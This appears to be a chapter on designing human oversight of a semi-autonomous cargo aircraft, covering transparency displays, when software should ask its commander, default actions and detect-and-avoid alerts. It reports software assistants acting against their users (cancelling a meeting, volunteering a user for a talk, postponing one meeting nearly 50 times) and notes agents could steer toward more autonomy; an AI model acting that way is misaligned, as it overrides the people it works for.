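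Requirements of this sort are scattered across standards and research papers. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 of them from 14 sources, including FAA and NASA standards, and sorts them into six broad categories. It separates status information, which keeps a person aware of what is going on, from decision support, such as a recommendation or an alert, which is meant to influence a choice. The distinction is useful for laying out a ground station. The fuel level can stay in a corner of the screen until the commander wants it, but a warning that the fuel will not cover the northern detour has to reach the commander before he or she approves the detour. The paper's example of good decision support also includes a notice that the software lacks the data to recommend anything, which designers can easily forget because there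 is no recommendation to display.

The commander should learn some of the software's limits before take-off. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, describes a 2013 proposal by the researcher Joseph Lyons. Lyons argued that if a robot can override a person's order, its operator should know when and why this can happen. The cargo aircraft can turn away from traffic without approval. A commander who first discovers this in flight may mistake a correct avoidance turn for a fault and try to cancel it.

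Lyons also wanted robots to monitor their operators and report signs of fatigue or distress, so that the machine could offer to take on more of the work.

### The three-level transparency model

Researchers call a machine transparent if its operator can tell what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The most widely used scheme for designing such displays is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It has three levels, matching the three parts of situation awareness:

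1. What the machine is doing and plans to do. ("Proposing a detour to the north.")
2. Why, including the constraints it considered. ("The southern route passes close to a growing storm.")
3. What it expects to happen, and how sure it is. ("Adds 6 minutes. The storm may drift towards this route.")

A display does not have to include all three. Chen and colleagues suggested that in an urgent situation an operator might need only the proposed action and its predicted result, not the reasons. According to Bhaskara, nobody had tested this by 2017.

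Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, ran the best-known test of the model. Their participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles defending a base. For every mission, software recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback, and the participant chose between them. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions. The display gave only the basic plan in one block, added the reasons in another, and added both reasons and uncertainty in the other. An uncertainty message might read "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

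The recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block. In those missions, the software read its sensors correctly but lacked outside information that the participant had received, such as an intelligence report or the military commander's intent. The cargo flight's commander is in the same position as the participant after hearing from the controller that the northern airspace is about to close.

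| What the display showed | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The top row is calculated from Bhaskara's figures for the two fuller displays and the gains between displays. A participant who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have chosen correctly in five missions out of eight, or 63%. Across both columns, participants who saw only the plan chose correctly about 68% of the time, hardly better than blind acceptance. This rose to about 80% when the display added reasons, and to about 86% when it added uncertainty as well. The reasons helped participants recognise both good and bad recommendations. The uncertainty barely helped them recognise good ones but helped considerably with bad ones, presumably because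 it showed them something worth checking.

Participants did not take longer to decide with the fuller displays, and their workload did not rise. Their trust in the software's suggestions, rated on a seven-point scale, was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, but their trust in its analysis of information did not change. Mercado and colleagues had expected trust in the analysis to stay the same because the supporting information displayed was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong.

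This is good evidence that reasons and uncertainty can help, but the conditions favoured them, because people have good reason to stay alert when software is wrong three times in eight. An aircraft's software would have to be far more reliable to enter service, and a commander who has seen it choose well five hundred times may not read the reasons the next time.

### Where later studies disagree

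A follow-up by Kimberly Stowers and colleagues separated predictions from uncertainty, which Mercado and colleagues had put in the same display. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, performance was again best with everything on the screen and workload again did not rise, but this time people took longer to decide as the display grew fuller. Bhaskara adds that participants found the display with uncertainty the least usable, even though they apparently performed best with it. A designer who relied on users' preferences might therefore have removed something that helped them.

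Showing uncertainty helped less in an experiment by Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues, in which people watched a robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed its predictions as well as its reasons. Adding uncertainty to the display brought no further improvement and did not increase trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports no increase in trust.

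In a study by Julia Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while watching for threats and answering messages. A software assistant sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the time of the report behind it, for instance "1 hour". People who saw the reason without the time accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw no reason, but people who also saw the time were about as complacent as those who saw no reason.

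Participants probably could not tell how to use the time of a report, since fog reported an hour ago might have cleared or thickened. In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about both routes, and the assistant's reasons no longer clearly helped. The reasons even seemed to hurt the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

More recent studies also disagree. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that more transparency led people to use automated advice more accurately and to reach correct decisions faster. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average, though this does not show that it has no effect. The word "transparency" covers a sentence about fog, a pie chart of vehicle speeds and a number that nobody can interpret, so an average over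 all of them does not help much in choosing a display.

*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, published in *Applied Ergonomics* in 2025, suggests that whether people can use the extra information may also depend on how well they control their attention. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that greater transparency improved the accuracy of people controlling uninhabited vehicles, but that letting them choose the level of transparency worked no better than a fixed setting.

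For the storm decision, the case for showing the commander the reasons for the recommendation is stronger than the case for showing anything else. Uncertainty seems worth adding when the commander can do something about it, such as asking the controller or looking at the radar picture. Otherwise it takes time to read and may make a weak recommendation look carefully considered.

### Explanations of a mistake

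In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, every reason on the screen was true. But an aircraft's sensors can mislead its software, which may then produce a clear explanation of something that never happened. This can lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence to the contrary.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, studied this with the river-search drones. They made five 90-second recordings of simulated missions in which four drones searched an area, each streaming video to the operator's screen. When a drone changed its behaviour, the screen displayed an explanation, for example that it had detected mist and would fly lower and slower to see better. Some of these explanations were false. Seventy-eight people recruited online, who had no drone experience,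 each watched one recording. Seven people with drone expertise each watched all five.

In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most of the online viewers (87.5%) noticed that it had started tracking, but they answered only 23% of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a recording in which a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experts also believed there was a person on the ground, although the video was on their screens.

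In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, an explanation did not protect people from a false detection, even when they had experience and only one event to think about. The results do not quite establish their conclusion that explanations make automation bias worse, because every recording included some explanation, so there was no group without one for comparison. Viewers of the false detection also complained far more often than the others that they had trouble recognising objects in the video, and some may have trusted the drone because they could not see well enough to disagree.

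Detailed explanations were also a problem. In two recordings, two drones reported events at almost the same time. With brief explanations, 64% of the online viewers followed both events, and 48% did with detailed ones. Each figure probably comes from about 16 people, so the difference is two or three viewers. But their comments are consistent with this difference, since the most common complaint in the whole study was that things happened too fast. More than 80% of viewers checked the video, or wanted to, when one drone reported one event, but only about 20% looked at both videos when two drones reported.

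Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded from this that a display should show the event and the drone's response together, next to the drone's symbol on the map, and leave out operating details such as exact changes of speed. It should also make the evidence easy to find, so that the person can check the claim.

They also tried to save space by giving a full explanation only when the software had low confidence in its decision. But in one recording, the software was highly confident that it had detected mist when there was none, so it gave no detailed explanation. Only two of the seven experts caught the error. Software that misjudges a situation may also be wrongly confident, and the commander would then get the least help when he or she most needed it.

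The remedy for the cargo aircraft is probably to send the commander evidence that its software has not interpreted. A "storm ahead" warning is the software's conclusion, but the commander can examine the radar picture behind it. Evidence from a different source, such as a weather service or another pilot, is even better because a fault in the aircraft's radar would corrupt both the picture and the conclusion.

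### Messages that nobody reads

A commander who is looking at something else can miss even a good message. A ground station can partly detect this with an eye tracker, a camera that measures where a person is looking. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy, with three semi-autonomous unmanned aircraft scouting ahead. When something important happened, such as the loss of an aircraft, the system added a message, a colour change or a flashing box only if the student did not look at the relevant part of the map display within three seconds.

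Each student completed one mission with the cues and one without, some starting with the cues and others without them. Jei and colleagues scored them out of 100 for the convoy's health, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. Overall, students scored higher with the cues, but the difference appeared only among those who started without them.

Practice may explain this pattern even if the cues help. Suppose the cues add ten points and practice from the first attempt adds another ten. Students who get the cues only on the second attempt would then score twenty points higher than on their first, while students who get them only on the first would score the same both times, because the gain from practice offsets the loss of the cues. Jei and colleagues also suggest that the cues may mainly help people who already know the task. They call for an experiment with separate groups to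 rule out the effect of learning.

The cues did not make students significantly faster at reaching their first decision after an interruption. Most students (88%) did not notice the cues, which Jei and colleagues take as a sign that the cues guided attention without annoying anyone. That is plausible, but it is also harder to be sure that the cues caused the improvement if most students did not notice them.

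An eye tracker would give the cargo aircraft's ground station its only hint about whether the commander's silence means agreement. Silence cannot mean agreement if the commander has not looked at the storm message, but even a look does not show that he or she understood it. The commander also cannot see a flashing box when turned away from the screen, so Jei and colleagues were preparing to add sounds.

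### Two messages about the storm

Suppose the cargo aircraft is flying east when its radar shows the storm. A poor message to the commander might read:

> Route change recommended: weather. Confidence 0.87. Data 12. Accept or reject?

The commander cannot tell which way the aircraft would turn. The confidence figure could refer to whether the storm exists, whether the new route is safe or whether it is better than the other routes. "Data 12" could mean that the weather data are twelve minutes old or that they reach twelve miles, the same fault as with the time in Wright and colleagues' convoy study. Worst of all, "accept" does not make clear whether the aircraft will turn before the controller has cleared the new route.

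A better message might read:

> There is a storm on the route, 40 miles and 13 minutes ahead. The aircraft is holding its present course. The proposed detour is to turn left to heading 053, pass 20 miles north of the storm and rejoin the route. It goes north because the southern route passes 8 miles from a growing storm. The detour would add 6 minutes, and the aircraft would land with 70 minutes of fuel. The storm may drift north, and the next radar check is in 2 minutes. It is not known whether the airspace to the north is open. The aircraft will not turn without your approval and a clearance.

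The first line states what will happen if the commander does nothing. The reason includes the rejected alternative, so a commander who knows that the southern storm is fading can object. The last line identifies what the aircraft does not know, so the commander can ask the controller about it. Missing information of this kind made the software wrong in Mercado and colleagues' experiment. The ground station would draw both routes over the radar picture, beside the text. The message could also set a deadline for a reply, based on how long the aircraft can wait.

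This message is about 80 words long, more than a commander can absorb while several other things are happening. The ground station could put a short version next to the aircraft's symbol, "Storm ahead, proposing north detour", and show the rest when the commander selects it. In this case the commander has thirteen minutes, enough time to read it all. If a light aircraft were seconds away, the commander would have time for only the action and its predicted result, such as "Turning right, will pass one mile behind."

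## When the aircraft should ask the commander

The better storm message ends with a request for the commander's approval, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-level scale. Levels 6 and 7 would leave the commander less to do, but the levels differ most in what the software does when the commander does not reply.

### The choices open to the software

| Choice | Message about the storm | If nobody replies |
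|---|---|---|
| Act and report | "Turned left to pass north of a storm." | The turn has already happened |
| Act unless stopped (management by exception) | "Turning left in 30 seconds unless you object." | The aircraft turns |
| Propose and wait (management by consent) | "Proposing a left turn. Approve?" | The aircraft holds its course |
| Hand the decision over | "Storm ahead, no recommendation. Choose a route." | The aircraft holds its course, with no plan ready |

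Handing the decision to the commander makes sense when the software has no basis for a recommendation, for example because half the radar picture is missing. But it takes the commander the most time, because he or she has to work out a route from scratch.

Software can sometimes act and ask at the same time. When one of the river-search drones described by Agrawal and colleagues is confident enough that it has found a person, it starts tracking and asks a human to confirm the sighting. A drone with less autonomy asks before it starts. Starting early is reasonable here because tracking the wrong object for a minute does little harm and is easy to stop. Turning off a cleared route before getting an answer is riskier, because other aircraft may be in the way.

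The choice can also change with conditions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people might let a drone with a good record track without confirmation, but withdraw that permission in weather its vision software has not been trained for.

### What pilots prefer, and what they check

Most of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* preferred management by consent, where the automation asks before acting, and the reason they gave most often was control. They leaned more towards management by exception, where the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered little. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, which may help to explain why they wanted to be asked first.

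Some evidence suggests that consent also works better. In 2002 Heath Ruff and colleagues compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulation where twelve people searched for targets with one, two and four unmanned aircraft. Software offered suggestions that were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Participants performed clearly better with consent than with either alternative. But the sample was small, and participants did not need a controller's permission before approving a suggestion.

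Checking a suggestion also takes time. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a later experiment in which people used three levels of automation to plan routes for simulated unmanned aircraft. They took longer when automation was high, because they were checking the work of an automated planner that sometimes made mistakes.

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied whether airline pilots check what the automation proposes before consenting to it. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances. Every descent contained a different problem that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct the automation's proposal. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of problem. In a goal conflict, the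 clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to "descend" to a height above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not expect.

The pilots often missed these problems, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example from real flight computers. On some aircraft, entering a new landing runway also deletes the height restrictions for the descent, because the designers assumed that a new runway would usually mean landing in the opposite direction. If the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and a pilot who approves the new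 runway also approves breaking them, usually without noticing.

Olson also describes a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page showing an error missed it because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. In a 1999 study, pilots were less aware of what the aircraft was doing when a system loaded clearances automatically. They were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above their own, and when the aircraft began to climb, some started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

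Trust also affected checking. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots were worse at detecting conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The second result is surprising, because a distrustful pilot would seem to have more reason to check.

Olson and Sarter did not test management by exception, so their results do not show that it would have been safer. They show that an approval is weak evidence that anybody has examined the proposal. When the cargo aircraft asks its commander to approve the northern detour, it should therefore list everything else the approval would change, such as a height restriction on the far side of the storm.

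### A rule for asking

Asking helps if the commander is likely to make a better decision than the software and to make it in time. A simple rule weighs this against the cost of the interruption. Let g be the expected loss that an answer in time would avoid, c the cost of interrupting the commander, T the time left before the aircraft has to act, and r the commander's mean reply time. The software should ask when

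g(1 − e^(−T/r)) > c

The expression in brackets is the chance that the commander answers within T. It assumes that reply times follow an exponential distribution, so a commander who has not yet answered is equally likely to answer in the next second however long the aircraft has waited.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the controller has cleared the cargo aircraft to pass the storm on either side, and only the side remains to be chosen. The software alone chooses the wrong side 10% of the time, and the commander does so 3% of the time. A wrong choice causes a loss of 100 units, counting fuel, delay and risk. The expected loss is therefore 10 if the software decides and 3 if the commander does, so g, the difference, is 7. Interrupting the commander causes a loss of 2, and the commander takes 40 seconds on average to reply. If no answer arrives in time, the aircraft follows its own recommendation.

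| Time left | Chance of an answer in time | Expected loss if the software asks | Expected loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 22% | 10.5 | 10 |
| 30 seconds | 53% | 8.3 | 10 |
| 60 seconds | 78% | 6.6 | 10 |
| 180 seconds | 99% | 5.1 | 10 |

With 180 seconds left, asking roughly halves the expected loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from the commander's own errors (3) and the interruption (2). Asking no longer reduces the expected loss when T falls below r × ln(g/(g − c)), which is 40 × ln(7/5), or about 13.5 seconds. This threshold doubles if the commander takes twice as long to reply. If g is smaller than c, the software should not ask, however much time is left.

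In this example, the aircraft turns if the commander doesn't answer. Under strict consent, it would hold its course towards the storm. Suppose the average loss from holding course is 60. Strict consent then raises the expected loss only from 5.1 to 5.6 when 180 seconds are left, because an answer almost always arrives, but from 8.3 to about 32 when 30 seconds are left. Pilots' preference for management by exception under time pressure therefore makes sense, provided that the software's own choice is better than doing nothing.

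### Where the rule breaks down

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- reply times are exponential;
- the commander's answers are equally good whether they are quick or slow;
- waiting does no harm until the deadline;
- an interruption costs the same at any moment, and one question does not affect the answer to the next;
- somebody knows the error rates and can put every cost on the same scale.

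The exponential assumption is the first to fail as time runs short. It makes an answer in the first second more likely than an answer in any later second, but nobody can read a message in one second. The full storm message takes perhaps 20 seconds to read. If no sensible reply can arrive before then, and the mean reply time is still 40 seconds, the break-even point moves from 13.5 seconds to about 27. So when between 13.5 and 27 seconds remain, the simple rule would have the software ask a question that the commander probably can't answer properly in time.

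A commander can still press "approve" after five seconds, but then the assumption about the quality of answers also fails. Approving without checking repeats any error the software made, so it avoids no loss. If the commander checks only some of the proposals, g shrinks in proportion. With 180 seconds left, asking is worthwhile only if the commander checks at least 29% of proposals. Olson and Sarter's findings on pilots suggest that designers should measure this share in a simulator before relying on it.

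The exponential distribution is also misleading when the commander has been silent for a long time. A long silence is evidence that he or she is busy, has not seen the message or has left the room. But the distribution implies that after three minutes without a reply, the commander is still likely to answer within about 40 seconds. Software that keeps waiting for the average reply time will wait too long in these cases.

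### Office assistants that had to decide whether to ask

The rule descends from work on office software. In 1999 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to arrange meetings. As Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, explains, the program estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar by itself. Each of these has one value if the user wants the calendar and another if not. The program picks the option with the highest expected value. Some invented values show how this works:

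| Option | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and about 86%, and open the calendar if it is higher. Asking is useful in the middle of the range because it is never very bad, even though in hindsight it would always have been better either to open the calendar at once or to leave the user alone.

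The values assigned to outcomes depend on the situation. An unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program should be more certain before opening one. Horvitz also let users set the two thresholds directly, without assigning values. An aircraft's designers would probably want to do the same, since a limit such as "never ask with less than 27 seconds left" is easier to test than a table of values.

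If the user did not reply, LookOut waited, then showed an apology and disappeared. It waited longer when it calculated that the user probably wanted help. Giving up was harmless because nothing happened if the calendar stayed closed, but an aircraft can't simply drop its question, since it is still flying towards the storm.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) dealt with this problem by planning for users who do not reply. Its software assistants, called Fridays, managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. An early version asked its user whether they would attend a meeting and then waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly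 research meeting because its user had not replied. Another volunteered its user for a presentation that he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an assistant needs a plan covering several transfers of control. They write "H" for giving the decision to the human, "A" for letting the software decide, and "D" for changing the arrangements to gain time, such as postponing a meeting. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the software decide". The storm example, with 180 seconds left, is H(180)A, in seconds.

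The expected value of a plan that asks and then acts at time T is

∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T)[Q_A − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, S(T) is the chance of no reply by T, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the software's decisions, and W is the penalty for waiting. For the storm, Q_H is −3, Q_A is −10 and W is zero until the deadline. With exponential replies, the formula reduces to −10 + 7(1 − e^(−T/r)). We get the rule above by subtracting c for the interruption and comparing the result with −10, the value of not asking.

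The fuller formula also covers decisions in which the harm from waiting grows gradually. Scerri and colleagues show that the software should take a decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the benefit of the person's judgement. If reply times are exponentially distributed and the harm does not accelerate, that point may never come, and the software should then leave the decision with the person indefinitely. Near a storm the harm does accelerate, because each mile flown makes the turn needed to avoid it sharper.

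Gaining time can be better than waiting or acting. Suppose the commander has only 30 seconds left to choose a side of the storm, and the controller allows the aircraft to fly a full circle, which takes two minutes. The commander then has 150 seconds, and the expected loss falls from 8.3 to 5.2, not counting any loss from the circle itself. The circle is therefore worth flying if it adds less than about 3 units of loss. According to Scerri and colleagues' model, extra time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate. It helps little if the commander nearly always answers at once or is unlikely to answer at all.

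The later Fridays used plans of this kind for about six months with ten users, monitoring nearly 700 meetings. For most users, they postponed at least half of the delayed meetings without being told to. This is good evidence that software can apply such plans continuously in everyday life. It is weaker evidence for an aircraft, where a wrong decision does far more harm than a mishandled meeting and the researchers could not have allowed so many mistakes to learn from.

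### When nobody answers

Every question to the commander needs a default, the action the aircraft takes if the deadline passes without an answer. A person should be able to reverse the default afterwards, it should stay within the aircraft's clearance, and the commander should know about it before take-off. The aircraft's second-best guess may be a better default than its best one. Horvitz recommended that software "doing less" should do it correctly when it is unsure. LookOut, for example, displayed a whole week of the calendar when it could not identify the day of a meeting.

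If the aircraft asks on final approach whether the runway is clear and gets no answer, climbing away is usually a good default because a landing cannot be undone. Climbing away takes a few minutes and leaves the commander free to try again.

If the controller has not cleared a detour around the storm, the aircraft has no such easy default. Only the commander can request a detour, and the commander is not answering. Slowing down only postpones the problem. The commander should therefore arrange a default in advance, for example by obtaining clearance for the aircraft to circle short of the storm until somebody replies. If the ground station has stopped acknowledging messages altogether, the link is probably lost, and the aircraft should follow its separate lost-link plan.

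A default action that is harmless once may become harmful when the aircraft repeats it. One Friday scheduling agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because each postponement looked reasonable by itself. Scerri and colleagues later prevented their software from rescheduling any meeting more than three times. For the cargo aircraft, the limit depends on fuel. It is expected to land with 70 minutes of fuel and needs at least 45, so it has 25 minutes for circling. That is enough for six four-minute circuits, and the aircraft needs a different plan before it begins the sixth.

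The best default also depends on the mission. Agrawal and colleagues describe a floating drone that searches for people who have fallen from ships. It usually flies back when its battery is low, but it cancels the return flight if it finds the victim and no other help is near. It then stays until its battery runs out, lands on the water and serves as a beacon. A person can switch the return flight back on.

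### Asking too often

When a wrong decision could have serious consequences, designers may make the software ask the commander whenever it has any doubt. Most of these questions will turn out to be unnecessary, because dangerous events are rare. Suppose the software checks the weather 1,000 times, and a storm calls for a detour in 10 of those cases. If it asks about 99% of the real cases and mistakenly asks about 5% of the others, it will ask roughly 59 questions, of which about 50 are needless.

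*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore automated advice. Designers often set the threshold for an alarm low because they assume that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. That may be right for a single alarm, but it leaves out how a false alarm affects the operator's response to later ones.

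The asking rule also leaves out a question's effect on how carefully the commander checks later ones, since c covers only the present interruption. Suppose a minor question would avoid a loss of 2.1 units and the interruption would cause a loss of 2, so the question barely passes the test. If questions like this reduce the share of storm proposals that the commander really checks from 90% to 80%, each later storm question avoids about 0.7 units less, which outweighs the 0.1 gained by asking the minor question.

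Better timing can reduce the loss from an interruption. If the commander is reading back a clearance to a controller, that loss might be 6 instead of 2, because the commander could mishear a height. With 180 seconds left, asking at once would give an expected loss of 9.1, while waiting 30 seconds for the radio exchange to end would give 5.2. LookOut similarly waited longer before offering help with long emails, because Horvitz found that people preferred to spend more time reading them before accepting. Saget and colleagues' interface would also have a component that decides whether to send each message and in what form.

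An aircraft that asks about some tasks and not others can cause a different kind of mistake. In the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people assigned tasks to unmanned aircraft and then planned their routes. They worked faster when both steps had a similar level of automation, and their performance suffered when only one step was highly automated. A follow-up experiment found further evidence of mode errors, which are actions based on a false belief about what the automation is doing. For example, a commander who has approved five detours may assume that the aircraft also asks before it changes height. A few simple categories that stay the same throughout the flight are probably safer than a separate rule for every task, even if a calculation favours the separate rules.

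Software that never asks is also dangerous. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali in Colombia wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered "R" in the flight computer. As Olson recounts, the computer selected a different beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost all the way round while it was descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that they were off course, and the aircraft hit the ground. The computer had no way to detect that a turn away from the destination should be confirmed with the crew. Asking them would have taken a few seconds, and the right answer could have prevented the crash.

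### Decisions reserved for a person

The operator can reserve some decisions for a person even when the expected benefit favours letting the aircraft decide. On the cargo flight, these might be accepting a new clearance, declaring an emergency, and choosing to land away from an airport while the aircraft still has enough height and time for other options. The aircraft is then prohibited from making these decisions without approval, however large the expected benefit. A high penalty for mistakes would not have the same effect, because if an unapproved emergency landing carried a penalty of 10,000 units, a large enough expected benefit would still outweigh it.

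Scerri and colleagues let their users write such prohibitions. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required their assistants to ask in situations where they knew they would always be available to answer. The researchers could not expect users to express this knowledge as numbers for how likely and how bad each outcome was, and the assistants might have made a very large number of mistakes before learning it from experience. The argument is stronger for aircraft emergencies. They are too rare for anybody to estimate the error rates well, and a guessed probability of 1 in 100,000 is a poor basis for taking a decision away from a person.

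The other main argument for reserving a decision for the commander is that it keeps authority and responsibility together. Olson reports that research in several fields has linked a split between them to poor performance. It may also matter who bears the risk. An aircraft choosing whether to come down in a field or a car park decides for people on the ground who never agreed to the preset weights it gives each outcome, and only a person can answer to them for that decision.

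Reserving a decision for the commander protects people only if the commander is able to make it. Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid that ignored the predicted movement of dangerous weather. Pilots were free to refuse its risky suggestions but often followed them, because the aid's reasoning was too complex for them to assess. If a commander were equally unable to assess the aircraft's plan for avoiding a storm, requiring their approval would add very little judgement. When a decision has to be made within a few seconds, as in avoiding a collision, waiting for a commander to respond over a delayed link could mean that nobody makes it in time.

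Scerri and colleagues' treatment of prohibitions suggests a partial solution. If users' rules forbid every action in some situation, the software treats the situation as forbidden and avoids any earlier step that might lead to it. Suppose the cargo aircraft may not choose an emergency landing site by itself. It should also refuse a route over an area where the link is unreliable and no airport is within gliding distance, even if that route saves ten minutes. If every route carries some risk of this kind, the operator has to accept a less strict rule or cancel the flight.

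People can later relax a reservation if experience justifies it, but the software should not do so by itself. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses how today's AI agents could use transfer-of-control plans. It notes that an agent can predict how its behaviour will affect how much work people delegate to it in future, and argues that gaining more autonomy is no substitute for respecting the limits the user has chosen. After 500 good detours, the cargo aircraft's operator might reasonably let it fly the next one without approval, but the aircraft has to keep asking until the operator does.

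## Avoiding collisions when time is short

The cargo aircraft's commander has nearly thirteen minutes to answer a question about a storm 40 miles away, but may have only one minute when the light aircraft is converging from the left. In that minute, the commander has to find the light aircraft on a traffic display, choose a manoeuvre, perhaps get a controller's permission, and send the manoeuvre over the command link.

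### From detection to manoeuvre

Detect and avoid works in five steps.

1. Detection. Sensors find the other aircraft. Many aircraft broadcast their position or reply to a radio signal. Others show up only on radar.
2. Prediction. Software extends both tracks to estimate when the two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
3. Alert. If that distance is too small, the ground station sounds an alert, graded by urgency.
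4. Guidance. The display marks headings and heights to avoid, or proposes one manoeuvre.
5. Manoeuvre. The commander sends a new heading or height, or the aircraft turns by itself.

*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) distinguishes two functions of these systems. One helps the remote pilot stay well clear of other aircraft, to keep conflicts from becoming collision hazards. The other issues resolution advisories as a last resort. The commander can choose between manoeuvres while staying well clear, but has almost no choice once an advisory is issued.

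### Well clear in numbers

Pilots judge by eye whether they are well clear of another aircraft, but software needs a definition. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) gives the usual values for en route flight as 4,000 feet horizontally, 450 feet vertically and 35 seconds. An aircraft loses well clear only when it is inside all three limits at once.

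- The 4,000 feet is a forecast of how far apart the aircraft will pass if neither changes course. Two aircraft ten miles apart can already be inside this limit.
- The 450 feet is the present difference in height. It is slightly less than the 500 feet that often separates instrument flights from visual ones, so a routine crossing does not count as a loss.
- The 35 seconds is roughly the time left until the aircraft are closest.

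Dividing distance by closing speed would be the obvious way to calculate the time, but it fails when two aircraft drift together slowly. At 4,200 feet apart and closing at 10 knots, they would seem to have more than four minutes. The standard therefore uses "modified tau":

(r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 feet. The formula gives the slow pair only 23 seconds, because the time reaches zero when the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart instead of when they meet. If the light aircraft closes on the cargo aircraft at 200 knots, the 35-second limit applies from about 13,000 feet, or just over two nautical miles.

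Near an airport, these values would cause constant alerts because aircraft in the landing pattern routinely pass close together. Rorie and Smith give the limits there as 1,500 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with no time limit. A near mid-air collision, by comparison, means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

RTCA, which writes US technical standards for aviation equipment, records that some members of its own committee doubted from the start whether the definition was usable and whether the system would be as safe as a pilot looking out for other aircraft. RTCA does not expect operators to need detect and avoid in the high-altitude airspace reserved for instrument flights, although aircraft there would still follow resolution advisories.

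### How the alert settles who is consulted

The alert also determines whether the commander should call the controller before manoeuvring. The times below are typical times until loss of well clear. The aircraft would be closest perhaps half a minute after that.

| Alert | When it sounds | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Traffic is near in height, but no loss is predicted | Watches it |
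| Corrective | About 60 seconds before a loss | Agrees a manoeuvre with the controller, then flies it |
| Warning | About 30 seconds before a loss | Manoeuvres at once and reports afterwards |
| Resolution advisory | A collision threatens | Follows the advisory at once, or lets the aircraft follow it |

Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, compared two NASA simulations to find out whether pilots behave this way. One had a single alert for any predicted loss of well clear, and the other had a corrective alert at 75 seconds and a warning at 25. With separate alerts, pilots got the controller's approval before 65% of manoeuvres that followed a corrective alert and 23% of those that followed a warning. With the single alert, they got approval before 34% of manoeuvres.

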